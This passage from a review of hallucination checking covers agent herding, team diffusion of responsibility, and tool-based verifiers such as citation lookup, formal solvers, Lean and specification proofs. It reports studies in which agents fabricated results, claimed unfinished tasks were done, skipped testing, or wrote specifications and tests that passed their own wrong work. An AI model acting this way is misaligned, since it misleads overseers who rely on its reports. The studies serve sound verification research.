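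All the agents shared the faulty evidence, so counting their reports or reading them offered little protection. Several reports can give different explanations that depend on the same unverified connection between facts, which may look like independent confirmation to a judge. The paper recommends recording which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. A deciding model could then detect that five approvals rest on one source.

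### Endorsements that influence later verdicts

Checkers can also lose their independence by seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose all five checkers must approve an answer, but they work in sequence and see a running count, and the last three copy the first two whenever those agree. Each accepted answer then has five recorded approvals, although only the first two checkers evaluated it. The pipeline accepts 16% of wrong answers instead of 1%, and rejects 19% of correct answers instead of 41%.

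In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a running count of earlier recommendations affects language models. They adapted an experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs, with or without seeing how often others had done so. In the new version, language-model agents saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some groups saw no counts, some saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, and some saw these counts with the songs sorted by popularity. The experiment covered 13 models, with 12,960 agents per model.

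The counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models. For every model, when the songs were listed in order of popularity, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did. Parallel groups of agents running the same model and reading the same songs ended up with different favourites.

By the study's main measure, models that saw only counts moved about nine times as far from their independent choices as people had. With a sorted list, they moved about four times as far as people. The comparison is rough because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with the sorted list, so the strongest current models may do better than most of those in the study.

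Song recommendations have no right answer, so these results show that agents influence each other, but not that the influence leads to errors. *Phantom Consensus* (2026), which comes closer to a checker's situation, recorded the private decisions of agents from nine models and then showed them ambiguous public signals from their peers. The signals could lead agents to misread what the others believed and abandon otherwise reliable private judgments. The group then settled on an answer that its members hadn't supported in private.

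The number of endorsements a model needs before it accepts a claim depends on the claim and on who endorses it. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told small models that some number of their ten peers had accepted a prediction about the next day's temperature in Boston, and calculated the probability that the model would accept it too. For Mistral 7B, the probability reached 50% with about two endorsements for a plausible temperature, five for a borderline one and ten for an implausible one. Qwen2.5-3B needed three endorsements from experts to accept a plausible temperature, and more than nine from unreliable sources.

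The curves were S-shaped, so one endorsement often had little effect but a few more had a large one. In simulated groups of 30 agents, an established belief stayed at full strength even after the researchers removed the permanent believers who had spread it. This suggests that a false claim is much harder to correct after a group has accepted it than to stop early.

But the standard instructions told the models that they tend to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, so the experiment partly measured how well they followed the prompt. Models told to be highly sceptical never accepted the claim, however many peers endorsed it. Such scepticism isn't a complete remedy, since a checker would also ignore a peer that had searched the catalogue. The predictions were also impossible to verify, unlike most claims in a fact-checking pipeline.

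Pipelines can avoid much of this by storing each checker's verdict before showing it any others. When agents need to see each other's answers, drawing those answers from less similar sources helps. In *one axis no brake*, models answered multiple-choice questions, saw a summary of how their peers had answered, and answered again. Using peers whose errors were less correlated cut harmful changes by a factor of about 2.2. Groups that began mostly wrong still settled confidently on wrong answers, and adding more agents or a stronger member didn't prevent this.

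### Problems outside every agent's task

Several checkers can also miss a fault because each works only on its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this as diffusion of responsibility, group members' tendency to leave a problem to others when each would have dealt with it alone. The study tested safety decisions, not hallucinations, so its results apply to fact-checking only by analogy.

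In one task, Claude agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They were told that the program should treat at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager divided it among eight coders. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

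On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem after noticing it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. There, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

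Srinivasan and colleagues found that neither adding review nor adding a group chat reliably brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. For review, they tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing each other, and the manager reviewing everyone, then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. The lead alone helped with most models in the sepsis task but less consistently in the recommender task.

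A fact-checking pipeline can have the same gap. If one checker looks at the arithmetic, another at the wording and a third at the format of the references, all three can approve the paragraph on shift work without any of them searching for Harland and Voss, and a unanimity rule would then pass it. Making one checker responsible for the whole text, with the power to send it back, would be a sensible precaution. However, Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and none of their tasks involved checking facts.

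## Checking with tools instead of model judgment

Mechanical checks vary in how much they leave to a model. The catalogue search that would expose Harland and Voss is mechanical, but a model may still decide what to search for or how to read the result.

### How much each check leaves to a model

| Check | What goes in | What decides the verdict | Hallucinations it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A theorem and a proof in a formal language | A program that tests every step against the rules of logic | Invented lemmas, invalid steps, gaps in an argument |
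| Code execution | A program and tests with known results | Whether the program runs and gives those results | Functions that don't exist, bugs that the tests reach |
| Arithmetic and database rules | A figure, the records behind it and a formula | Whether the figure agrees with the calculation | Made-up figures, real figures from the wrong year or unit |
| Citation lookup | A reference | Whether a catalogue has a matching record | Invented works, wrong authors, titles or years |
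| Web search read by a model | A claim and the pages a search returns | The model's reading of those pages | Potentially any false claim that the pages contradict |

A proof checker relies least on a model's judgment. In *Ax-Prover*, Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks each step. The system accepts a proof only if the file compiles without errors and contains no "sorry", a placeholder for a missing step. The second condition is needed because a file containing "sorry" still compiles, with a warning. The agent that writes the proofs sometimes stops while errors remain, so a separate agent runs the check again. That agent is also a language model, but its job is to apply these two conditions rather than judge the mathematics.

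Running code also exposes hallucinated functions, because the program stops with an error message when it reaches a call to a function that doesn't exist, while an ordinary bug shows up only if a test happens to trigger it.

The other checks involve more choices. To test a figure from a company's accounts, someone has to pick the right records and formula. A catalogue search needs a rule for how similar two titles must be to count as the same work. A web search only supplies text, and a model decides whether it supports the claim.

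The less mechanical checks also cover more claims. A proof checker can't verify a sentence about how long nurses sleep, but a model with a search engine can try to verify almost any sentence. A developer therefore can't use the strictest check for everything.

### One citation in three steps

Checking the reference to Harland and Voss means answering three questions:

1. Does the work exist? A program searches several catalogues for the title and measures how closely each result matches it.
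2. Do the details match? If the search finds the article, the program compares the authors, year, journal and identifier with the catalogue record. If the record gives 2017, the year in the reference is wrong.
3. Does the work support the claim? The article might report a difference of fifty minutes instead of ninety, or find it only in the first week of night shifts.

*CiteCheck* (2026) checks whether a cited work exists and whether the citation gets its details right. It sorts references into three groups. An exact citation matches a real publication, a minor hallucination gets some details of a real publication wrong, and a major hallucination has no plausible match. These labels don't cover whether the work supports the sentence that cites it. Only that check needs judgment, because it requires reading the article.

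Because catalogues have gaps, *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) adds a class for references whose status is unclear from the evidence. Its system correctly sorted 97.55% of 2,450 test references into three classes. These references were synthetic and already split into title, authors and year, which makes them easier to check than a typical reference list.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses a statistical method to account for real references that are missing from catalogues. It checked the titles cited in very large collections of papers, including about 1.5 million preprints, and found that the share of references without a match rose sharply in 2023. It counts only the excess over the level before language models as hallucinated, which gives an estimate for the whole literature without labelling any single reference as invented.

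A program can answer the first two questions, but many systems use a model for them too, because correct references to the same paper can differ. One list may give an author as "J. Harland" and another as "Harland, Jane M.", and a preprint may appear a year before the journal version. Fixed rules can allow for these differences, but each allowance also lets some wrong details through.

### Testing citation checkers

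*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares its own lookup pipeline with general language models and GPTZero, a commercial detector, on two sets of references. The first set has 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 with deliberate errors, such as a changed word in the title, an extra author or a made-up identifier. The second comes from real manuscripts and has 2,889 correct references and 467 that are wrong or invented.

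One model in the pipeline extracts the reference from the document. The system then looks for it among references it has already verified, searches the web if that fails, and finally tries scholarly sources such as Google Scholar. Gemini 3 Flash compares the fields under fixed rules, which are strict about titles and more lenient about authors, venues and years. The system rejects the reference if any field doesn't match under these rules.

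The paper's counts give these rates:

| Checker | Deliberate errors: false acceptance | Deliberate errors: false rejection | Real manuscripts: false acceptance | Real manuscripts: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 11% | 82% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 14% | 25% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 94% | 25% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 0% | 22% | 48% |
| GPTZero | 28% | 17% | 28% | 47% |
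| Lookup pipeline | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 rejected none of the genuine references in the first set and almost half of those in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected nearly all of the genuine references in the first set but only about a quarter in the second. The pipeline's rates barely changed between the sets, but a developer who had tested either model on only one set would have badly misjudged how it performs on the other.

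The general models were also able to search, so the comparison isn't simply between models with tools and models without them. When Shi and colleagues tried such models through their web interfaces, the models did not reliably search even when told to, and it was unclear what evidence they had used. The pipeline's advantage may come largely from requiring a search. The size of that advantage is less certain, because the same team built both the pipeline and the benchmark, and labelled the references with a similar process of web search followed by manual checks. The general models are also about a year old.

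The pipeline took about a quarter as long as GPT-5.2 and about as long as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The listed price was $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, compared with $1.75 and $14 for GPT-5.2. These per-token prices don't give the cost of checking one reference.

Requiring every field to match makes some false rejections almost inevitable. If each of five comparisons had an independent 1% chance of wrongly finding a mismatch, the pipeline would reject about 5% of genuine references, which is close to the measured rate. On the real manuscripts, where 14% of references were wrong, a quarter of the references it flagged were genuine. If only 1% were wrong, it would flag about 61 of every 1,000 references, and 51 of those would be genuine. A person can settle these false alarms quickly, because each comes with a report of the evidence and comparing two records is much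 faster than comparing two arguments.

### Search results instead of memory

Researchers have given critics tools since at least 2023, when Gou, Shao and colleagues published *CRITIC*. In their method, ChatGPT answered a question, searched Google for evidence about its own answer, wrote a critique and revised. It saw at most 400 characters from the top result of each search and could make up to three corrections. In the paper's error analysis, hallucinations fell from 36% to 7%.

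To find out how much the search contributed, Gou and colleagues also ran the method without it, so that the model had to produce the evidence from memory. The table gives the share of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched a reference answer, on 500 questions from each set:

| Question set | First answer | Critique from memory | Critique with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (general facts) | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
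| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |

On AmbigNQ and HotpotQA, most of the improvement depended on the search. With an older model, text-davinci-003, critique without search made no difference on average. In school mathematics, the tool mattered less. When ChatGPT wrote programs to solve the problems, critique raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.0% without running the code and to 78.2% with it. A model can find many calculation errors by rereading its work, but it needs an outside source for facts it never knew.

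The search also made the model better at recognising its own errors. On HotpotQA, it judged its own answers correctly 54.0% of the time from memory and 76.5% with search. On TriviaQA, it scored 83.8% from memory, which is worse than the 86.4% it would have scored by accepting every answer, and 88.2% with search. Checking this way takes longer because every round adds searches and another model call. Gou and colleagues found that the extra time grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

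More recently, *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined methods that score the reasoning a model gives for a programming task. On a benchmark of 732 explanations, three existing methods, none of which looked anything up, missed 709 errors and raised 360 false alarms between them. If each method scored every explanation, they accepted about 63% of the flawed explanations and rejected about 34% of the sound ones, which is hardly better than guessing.

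Many of the mistakes came from judging without evidence, and 85% of these were missed errors. For example, without the documentation, a scorer can't confirm an explanation that relies on how a software library behaves. In one method, the scorer first wrote its own reference answer and compared the explanation with it. Of the mistakes traced to this step, 97% were missed errors, because the scorer's answer contained the same error as the explanation.

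Li and colleagues then built VERA, a model judge that can search the web to check technical claims. They measured how often a judge scores a sound explanation above a flawed one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. VERA improved on the earlier methods by up to 0.26. This large gain can't be credited to search alone, because VERA also uses a different prompt and a second step that lowers the score of overconfident answers to ambiguous tasks. A fairer comparison would be a judge with the same prompts but no search.

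### Tools and models checking the same answers

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison between a tool and a model. The paper's own system and model judges checked the same fixed answers to questions about companies' annual reports. The errors were wrong figures, including real numbers from the wrong year or unit, which are hard to spot because they look genuine.

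US companies file their accounts with machine-readable labels that record what each number measures, its period and its unit. VeriFin uses these labels in four steps:

1. A language model reads the question and proposes which figures and formula the check needs.
2. A program finds the figures in the filing. It takes the formula from the question, the filing or a fixed list of definitions, never from the answer under review.
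3. Z3, a program that tests whether a set of mathematical conditions can all hold at once, checks the answer against the calculation, allowing only for rounding.
4. The system accepts or rejects the answer, or abstains if it can't establish a figure or formula.

One question is about Apple's operating expenses in 2025. The filing lists $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration, which add up to $62,151 million. If a model answered with the 2024 total, $57,467 million, a model judge might find that number in the table and approve it. VeriFin would reject it because it doesn't match the sum for 2025.

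The independent calculation matters because model judges rely heavily on the information they are given. Ma, Wang and colleagues found in *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) that judges preferred a wrong value they could see to a correct one whose source was missing from their input, and that a separately derived reference largely fixed this.

Of the answers written by Qwen3-30B, the model judge accepted 166 correct and 87 wrong ones, so about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones. Changing the model judge's threshold could not have both increased the number of correct answers accepted and reduced the number of wrong ones.

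In a comparison that included 92 wrong answers, VeriFin accepted none of them, while the four other methods accepted between 6 and all 92. It abstained on 1.2% of the answers and was right about 92.2% of the rest. The other 7.8% must be correct answers that it rejected, since it accepted no wrong ones. That is about 46 of the 508 correct answers, or 9%, if the comparison covered all 600 questions in the set. VeriFin may still accept some wrong answers, since a system that accepts 3% of them on average would have about a 6% chance of accepting none out of 92.

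The 600 questions also suit VeriFin unusually well, because Hall and colleagues built them from the calculations that companies declare in their filings, and VeriFin uses the same declarations to find its formulas. VeriFin also accepted no wrong answers on selected numerical questions from two other collections, but it can't check claims about strategy or explanations for falling sales.

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the conduct of AI agents. For example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. FormalJudge splits the request into simple facts, such as the total cost, arrival date and check-in date. A program reads the facts it can from the booking records, and a model supplies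 the rest. The model then writes the requirements as formal rules, and Z3 tests them. The booking passes the budget rule but fails the date rule, although the published date rule would wrongly pass a hotel stay that starts a day late.

The same model, Claude Opus 4.5, served as judge in every method. These are averages over agents running on seven different models:

| What the judge looked for | Model judge | Model judge that runs Python | FormalJudge |
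|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Broken requirements | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Fabricated results | 65% | 75% | 94% |

The test closest to hallucination was the one on fabricated results, where agents could invent a file or claim to have finished a task they had not. A model judge that received only a tidier version of the agent's records scored 74%, so running Python added almost nothing in this test. The large gain came when the model answered small factual questions instead of giving an overall verdict, and the solver combined the answers.

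It is less clear how far these figures reflect correct verdicts, because no person labelled the cases. The "right" verdict was the majority view of three models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself, so the table measures agreement with a panel of models. If the panel shared a mistake, a method that avoided it would lose points. The figures also combine false acceptance with false rejection. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the model's work in splitting up the request and extracting the facts.

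### Strict rules and lenient models

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use when training models. These checkers usually have an answer key, which most critic pipelines lack. A rule-based checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the key, while a model-based one reads both and decides whether they agree.

Rules tend to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. A simple text comparison, for example, treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different. In one audit of 226,000 responses that a rule had rejected, 38.5% were correct. Rules rejected 7–14% of correct answers on average in mathematics, but 42–65% in general science, where there are more ways to phrase an answer. Settings also matter, as four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that only rewrote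 the answer key.

Models tend to make the opposite mistake, accepting wrong answers. On the same set of competition problems, a rule-based checker accepted none of the wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. A model-based checker accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. At these rates, if 200 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the rule-based checker would accept 717 correct answers and no wrong ones, while the model-based checker would accept 670 correct answers and 67 wrong ones.

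Rewriting the rule to recognise more formats would usually be better than having a model recheck the answers the rule rejects. In this example, the model would recheck 83 correct answers and 200 wrong ones. If its error rates stayed the same, it would accept 70 of the correct answers and 67 of the wrong ones.

Persuasive or odd text can also mislead a model-based checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Llama 3 70B approved 80.6% of responses that consisted of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, and GPT-4o approved 14.6%. In another study, a model-based checker without an answer key went from accepting 32% of wrong answers to 83% as the generator became stronger. Better models evidently make more convincing mistakes, but how convincing an answer sounds doesn't affect a comparison with an answer key.

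Rule-based checkers are sometimes too lenient, and models are sometimes too strict. One rule-based checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. In one test, the model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Software tests are mechanical but tend to be lenient, because they miss any bug they don't trigger. Tests written by models, however, often reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker is too lenient or too strict depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a rule or a model. Developers still have to measure how often a checker accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones.

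### Proofs checked in Lean

Mechanical checking has gone furthest in mathematics. A proof checker doesn't need an answer key, accepts any valid proof of the result, and can handle arguments too long for people to review with confidence. It also catches errors that a fluent explanation hides, because a step that doesn't follow from the previous ones won't compile.

The main obstacle used to be the labour of translating a proof into Lean, and AI has removed much of it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, and the model that found them also wrote a Lean proof of each. The company estimated that finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens, not including the translation into Lean (thezvi, *OpenAI's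 Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

Very large proofs can still require far more computing power to check than a typical paper does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

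Translating a published proof into Lean can expose faults that its readers missed. Breen and colleagues worked with a cryptography researcher on a recent result about matrices that help secure encryption methods. Trying to write the proof in Lean revealed a subtle gap in the informal argument, and the researcher had a complete, checked version after two days on a laptop.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, a case that illustrates the contrast between checked and unchecked work. It withdrew three of them less than a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it.

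About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Xena confirms that none of the three withdrawn ones did. Human and model readers easily miss a plus that should be a minus, but a proof checker would have rejected the faulty argument if someone had tried to formalise it.

The three withdrawals are weak evidence about how reliable the two groups of manuscripts are. All three trace back to a single error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so the error could easily have fallen in that group by chance. Lean code also doesn't guarantee that a paper's main theorem is proved. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with code, the code doesn't state that theorem.

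## What tool checks miss

A mechanical check tests only the property it was given and cannot show that this is the property the reader cares about. For example, a proof checker can work correctly and still accept a sound proof of the wrong theorem. A catalogue search can show only that a record matches a reference, and a test suite can show only that a program gives the expected results on the inputs in the suite.

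### A sound proof and an unresolved bug

In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects to Claude Opus 4.8. In one version of the experiment, Claude had to repair the code, write a specification (an exact statement of what the repaired code must do) and formally prove that a simplified model of its repair met that specification. The researchers then ran hidden tests to see whether the repair had resolved the reported issue.

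One report was about Django, a toolkit for building websites. A form with separate fields for day, month and year crashed if a user entered a year such as 1234567821345678. Python has one error for impossible dates, such as 31 February, and another for numbers too large to process, and Django handled only the first.

1. The model extended the existing error handler to cover both errors. The form stopped crashing and returned the text "1234567821345678-1-1".
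2. It wrote a specification with two outcomes. A valid date gives a formatted date, and anything else gives a fallback. The specification didn't say what text the fallback should contain.
3. The proof checker accepted the proof on the first attempt, in 27 seconds.
4. The model confirmed that the crash was gone and submitted its work.

When a number is too large, the official repair returns "0-0-0", which the form rejects as an invalid date. The hidden tests checked for this, and the model's repair failed them.

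The proof was correct, but the specification gave two different errors the same result, so it had two outcomes where the task had three. Both the right repair and the wrong one therefore satisfied it. Ruling out the wrong repair required a specification that separated the two errors and stated the exact text for each. The model's reading was understandable, since the title of the bug report mentions only the crash. In a separate run, the same model again wrote a specification that gave both errors the same result.

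### Accepted proofs and passed tests

The 500 issues in that run divide as follows:

| | Issue resolved | Issue not resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Proof accepted | 429 | 69 |
| No accepted proof | 2 | 0 |

Of the 500 repairs, 86.2% resolved the issue. Of the 498 with an accepted proof, 86.1% did, so keeping only those repairs would not have raised the success rate. Every failed repair had an accepted proof. The model had chosen what to prove and could keep trying until the proof passed.

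With a correct specification, the model resolved 94.0–96.2% of the issues, compared with 85.0% without one. Some of the gain came from learning which functions to change. But the benefit disappeared on a second set of much larger tasks, where the model resolved 61.2% without a specification and 55.8–59.9% with a correct one.

Checking the specification was more informative than checking the proof. Ma and colleagues had a panel of model auditors review 2,000 specifications that Opus had written for itself. The auditors did not see the repairs or their test results. The issue remained unresolved in 2.1% of cases where they accepted the specification, compared with 22.3% where they rejected it. Keeping only the repairs whose specifications were accepted would raise accuracy from 85.1% to 97.9%, but it would discard 58% of the successful repairs. The audit might do worse in practice, because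 auditors elsewhere in the study could consult the official repair, which doesn't exist for a new bug.

Ordinary tests also miss faulty repairs. When Opus worked unaided, its repairs passed all the hidden tests on 85.0% of the issues. A second model then searched for inputs that made those repairs fail, and a program confirmed each finding by checking that the repair failed and the official one didn't. After this search, only 58.2% of the issues still had a repair with no known failure, so nearly a third of the repairs that had passed every test were faulty. The paper's figure is about a quarter because it is a share of all 500 issues.

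Security flaws get through in the same way, because tests rarely include an attack. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent systems on security-related programming tasks. In 170 of 1,030 runs, the code passed the available checks but still had a confirmed vulnerability. In one case, the original program built a system command from whatever a user typed, which lets an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The code still passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

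In 48.2% of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection. In 30.6% it introduced a new vulnerability, and in 21.2% its protection was inadequate. Some of the systems used a model as a reviewer, but these reviewers didn't stop the confirmed failures. The 170 cases exclude flaws that reviewers caught and fixed, so they don't show how many flaws reviewers catch. All seven systems ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and weak model, so the failure rate probably doesn't apply to current models.

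### One misreading in both the work and the test

Suppose a shop asks for free delivery on orders over £50, and a model misreads this as £50 or more. It writes a program that gives free delivery at exactly £50, then a test that checks for this. The test passes because the same misreading produced the program and the test.

Sion and April argue in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) that this is one of three reasons not to rely on an agent's own tests. The other two are that an agent may write code that passes the tests without doing the job, and that it may write correct code but test only part of it, so a later change can break the untested part without anyone noticing.

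Their experiment found only the last of these problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, such as a room-booking system, five times each. All 15 programs were correct, so there was no misreading for the tests to share. To compare test writers, the researchers used 46 versions of the services with deliberate faults:

| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
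| Same model, fresh session, saw only the specification | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh session, also saw the code | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh session, specification first and code later | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, specification first and code later | 85.1% |

The fresh session with both stages did significantly better than the builder, but they differed on only 12 of the 46 faults and did equally well on one of the three services. GPT-5.5 added nothing, but with only one model from each company, the experiment can't show whether this was due to the model's ability or to which company made it.

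Fewer than 1% of the extra tests from the best arrangement were wrong, but one failed test is enough to block a program, so the wrong tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs. The original count was 14, because the researchers' software ran some tests without the inputs they needed, and those tests failed on every program. In one run, the builder identified this fault and left its correct code alone.

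Two other studies bear more directly on shared misreadings. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote tests from a specification without seeing any code. The researchers ran the tests on a correct program by a person and on wrong programs that the same model had written for the same request:

| Model | Correct human program accepted | Model's own wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
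| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 49% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 17% |

Fable 5's tests passed its own wrong programs more often than the correct human program, which is what we would expect if its tests and programs shared a misreading of the specification. However, the second figure for Fable 5 comes from only seven software projects, and GLM-5.2's tests showed the opposite pattern. Some tests may also have rejected the human program over details that the specification left open.

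*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) compared tests written by the model that did the work with tests written by a different model. The models repaired programs after a change in the software those programs relied on, and each model's tests then checked every model's repairs. Wrong repairs passed in 16.1% of attempts when the same model wrote the repair and the tests, and in 18.7% when different models did. Still, a model that misread the release notes tended to write tests that agreed with its misreading. Both findings can be true if different models misread the same notes, which would fit the correlated errors described earlier. The test writer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it also wrote the repair. Tests by the small Qwen3-8B let through 24% of wrong repairs, compared with 7% for the study's separate test writer.

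*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) warns that tests written after the code can reflect the interpretation of the task built into that code, especially when the request is ambiguous. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) gave the same test writer different inputs. A full specification helped, and splitting it into a checklist helped only slightly more.

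Writing tests from the specification first can also expose ambiguity in the specification. In Sion and April's experiment, the fresh session raised at least one question about the specification in 91.1% of runs at this stage. The researchers had deliberately left some points open, including whether an empty payment key was valid. The fresh session often asked about the empty key, and the builder never did.

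### Testing the checker

If a model writes the checking program, someone has to check that program too. For each of 222 tasks, *VerifierBench* asked 19 models to write a program that would accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2–96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1–70.2% of the valid ones.

Most of the false rejections came from programs that rejected everything. In archived records for nine of the models, such programs caused 87.9–96.0% of each model's false rejections. In one task involving a customer's credit card, the checker's list of permitted operations omitted a harmless lookup that the task allowed, so the checker rejected all nine valid solutions.

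A checker that rejects everything gets every bad case right, but it can be caught with a single known good case. In a separate batch of 222 checkers written by GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 rejected everything, and these caused 93.3–95.5% of the false rejections. Assuming every task had the same number of valid solutions, the remaining checkers wrongly rejected only about 2–4% of those solutions. Trying one good solution on each checker would have identified the checkers behind most of the false rejections, although about a third of the tasks would still have needed a new checker. Known bad cases are also necessary, because a checker that accepts everything gets every good case right.

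The models could test their checkers while writing them, but often did so badly. The researchers closely examined 16 faulty checkers. The agent submitted eight of them even though no valid solution had ever passed. It had tested the other eight only with solutions that its mistaken rule allowed. For example, one checker wrongly rejected repairs to certain files, but all of the agent's sample repairs were to a different file. Tests of a checker should therefore include several different valid solutions, preferably from someone other than the checker's author.

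Developers can also use known cases to improve a checker. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had models repeatedly revise checking programs using answers already labelled right or wrong. The method favours programs that correctly classify more than half of the right answers and more than half of the wrong ones, which rules out programs that accept or reject everything. On a test of calls to software functions, the revisions raised the F1 score of GPT-5.4's checkers from 30.1 to 85.1. On answers from a different generator, the score was 49.7 both before and after the same revisions. A developer who changes the generator should therefore test the checker again.

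Some checkers pass an answer because they find nothing to check. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a program that was meant to catch invented legal citations but accepted one. The program looked only for citations to the series of law reports on its reference list, and the invented case was cited to a different series, so the program never examined it. A citation checker that recognised only certain journals could pass Harland and Voss in the same way.

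The researchers found 47 such checks in code that had already passed review and shipped. After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, but these contained the same kinds of fault that had guided the repairs. When the researchers introduced a new kind of damage, the checks accepted 23.3%. Testing a checker on known bad cases can show that it catches those faults, but it gives little evidence about faults that nobody thought to include.

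### Claims that no tool can settle

Suppose the student replaces Harland and Voss with a real article about nurses' sleep. Tools can then check a good deal of the new paragraph, but each check leaves a question open:

| Part of the paragraph | What a tool can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation: "Night work harms nurses' health" | The article reports less sleep on night shifts | Whether that much lost sleep amounts to harm |
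| Causal explanation: "Night shifts cause the sleep loss" | The two groups' averages differ | Whether nurses who already slept less chose night work |
| Emphasis: four sentences on one small study | The length of the passage and the size of the study | Whether the study deserves that much space |
| Omission: no mention that the difference faded after a week | The text lacks an item on a checklist | What belongs on the checklist |

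Tools can provide evidence on all four. For instance, a statistical program can adjust for the nurses' earlier sleep if someone has measured it. But a person has to decide which other differences between the groups could matter, and the program can't confirm that the list is complete.

The Django bug raised the same difficulty. Ma and colleagues' auditors could test four of the five properties required of the second specification for that bug by running software. The fifth was whether the specification covered everything the issue required, and the researchers conclude that no machine can decide this. All three auditors, which were language models, still found that something was missing. They could compare the specification with the official repair, just as a reader who knows the literature can notice a missing study.

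Tools should check whatever can be stated exactly, such as whether a reference exists or a total is correct. Models are useful for finding possible faults, particularly when something else can confirm them. In the search for faulty repairs, a model proposed inputs and a program tested them. For a written claim, a model could quote a passage that seems to contradict it, and a program could confirm that the passage is in the source. Deciding whether the passage contradicts the claim still takes judgment, and a person should do it when the consequences are serious.

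People also need to decide what the tools should check. Sion and April propose that a person approve a list of requirements before the work begins, because the list doesn't grow with the amount of code. This saves effort only when the work is large. In the first set of 500 bugs, the formal specifications averaged about 29 lines and the official repairs changed about 14 lines, so reading the repair would have been quicker. In the set of larger tasks, the repairs changed an average of 146 lines, while the specifications covered no more functions than before. Similarly, a person can compare one paragraph with its source, but for a long report it makes more sense to choose the claims that matter most and decide what evidence each one needs.

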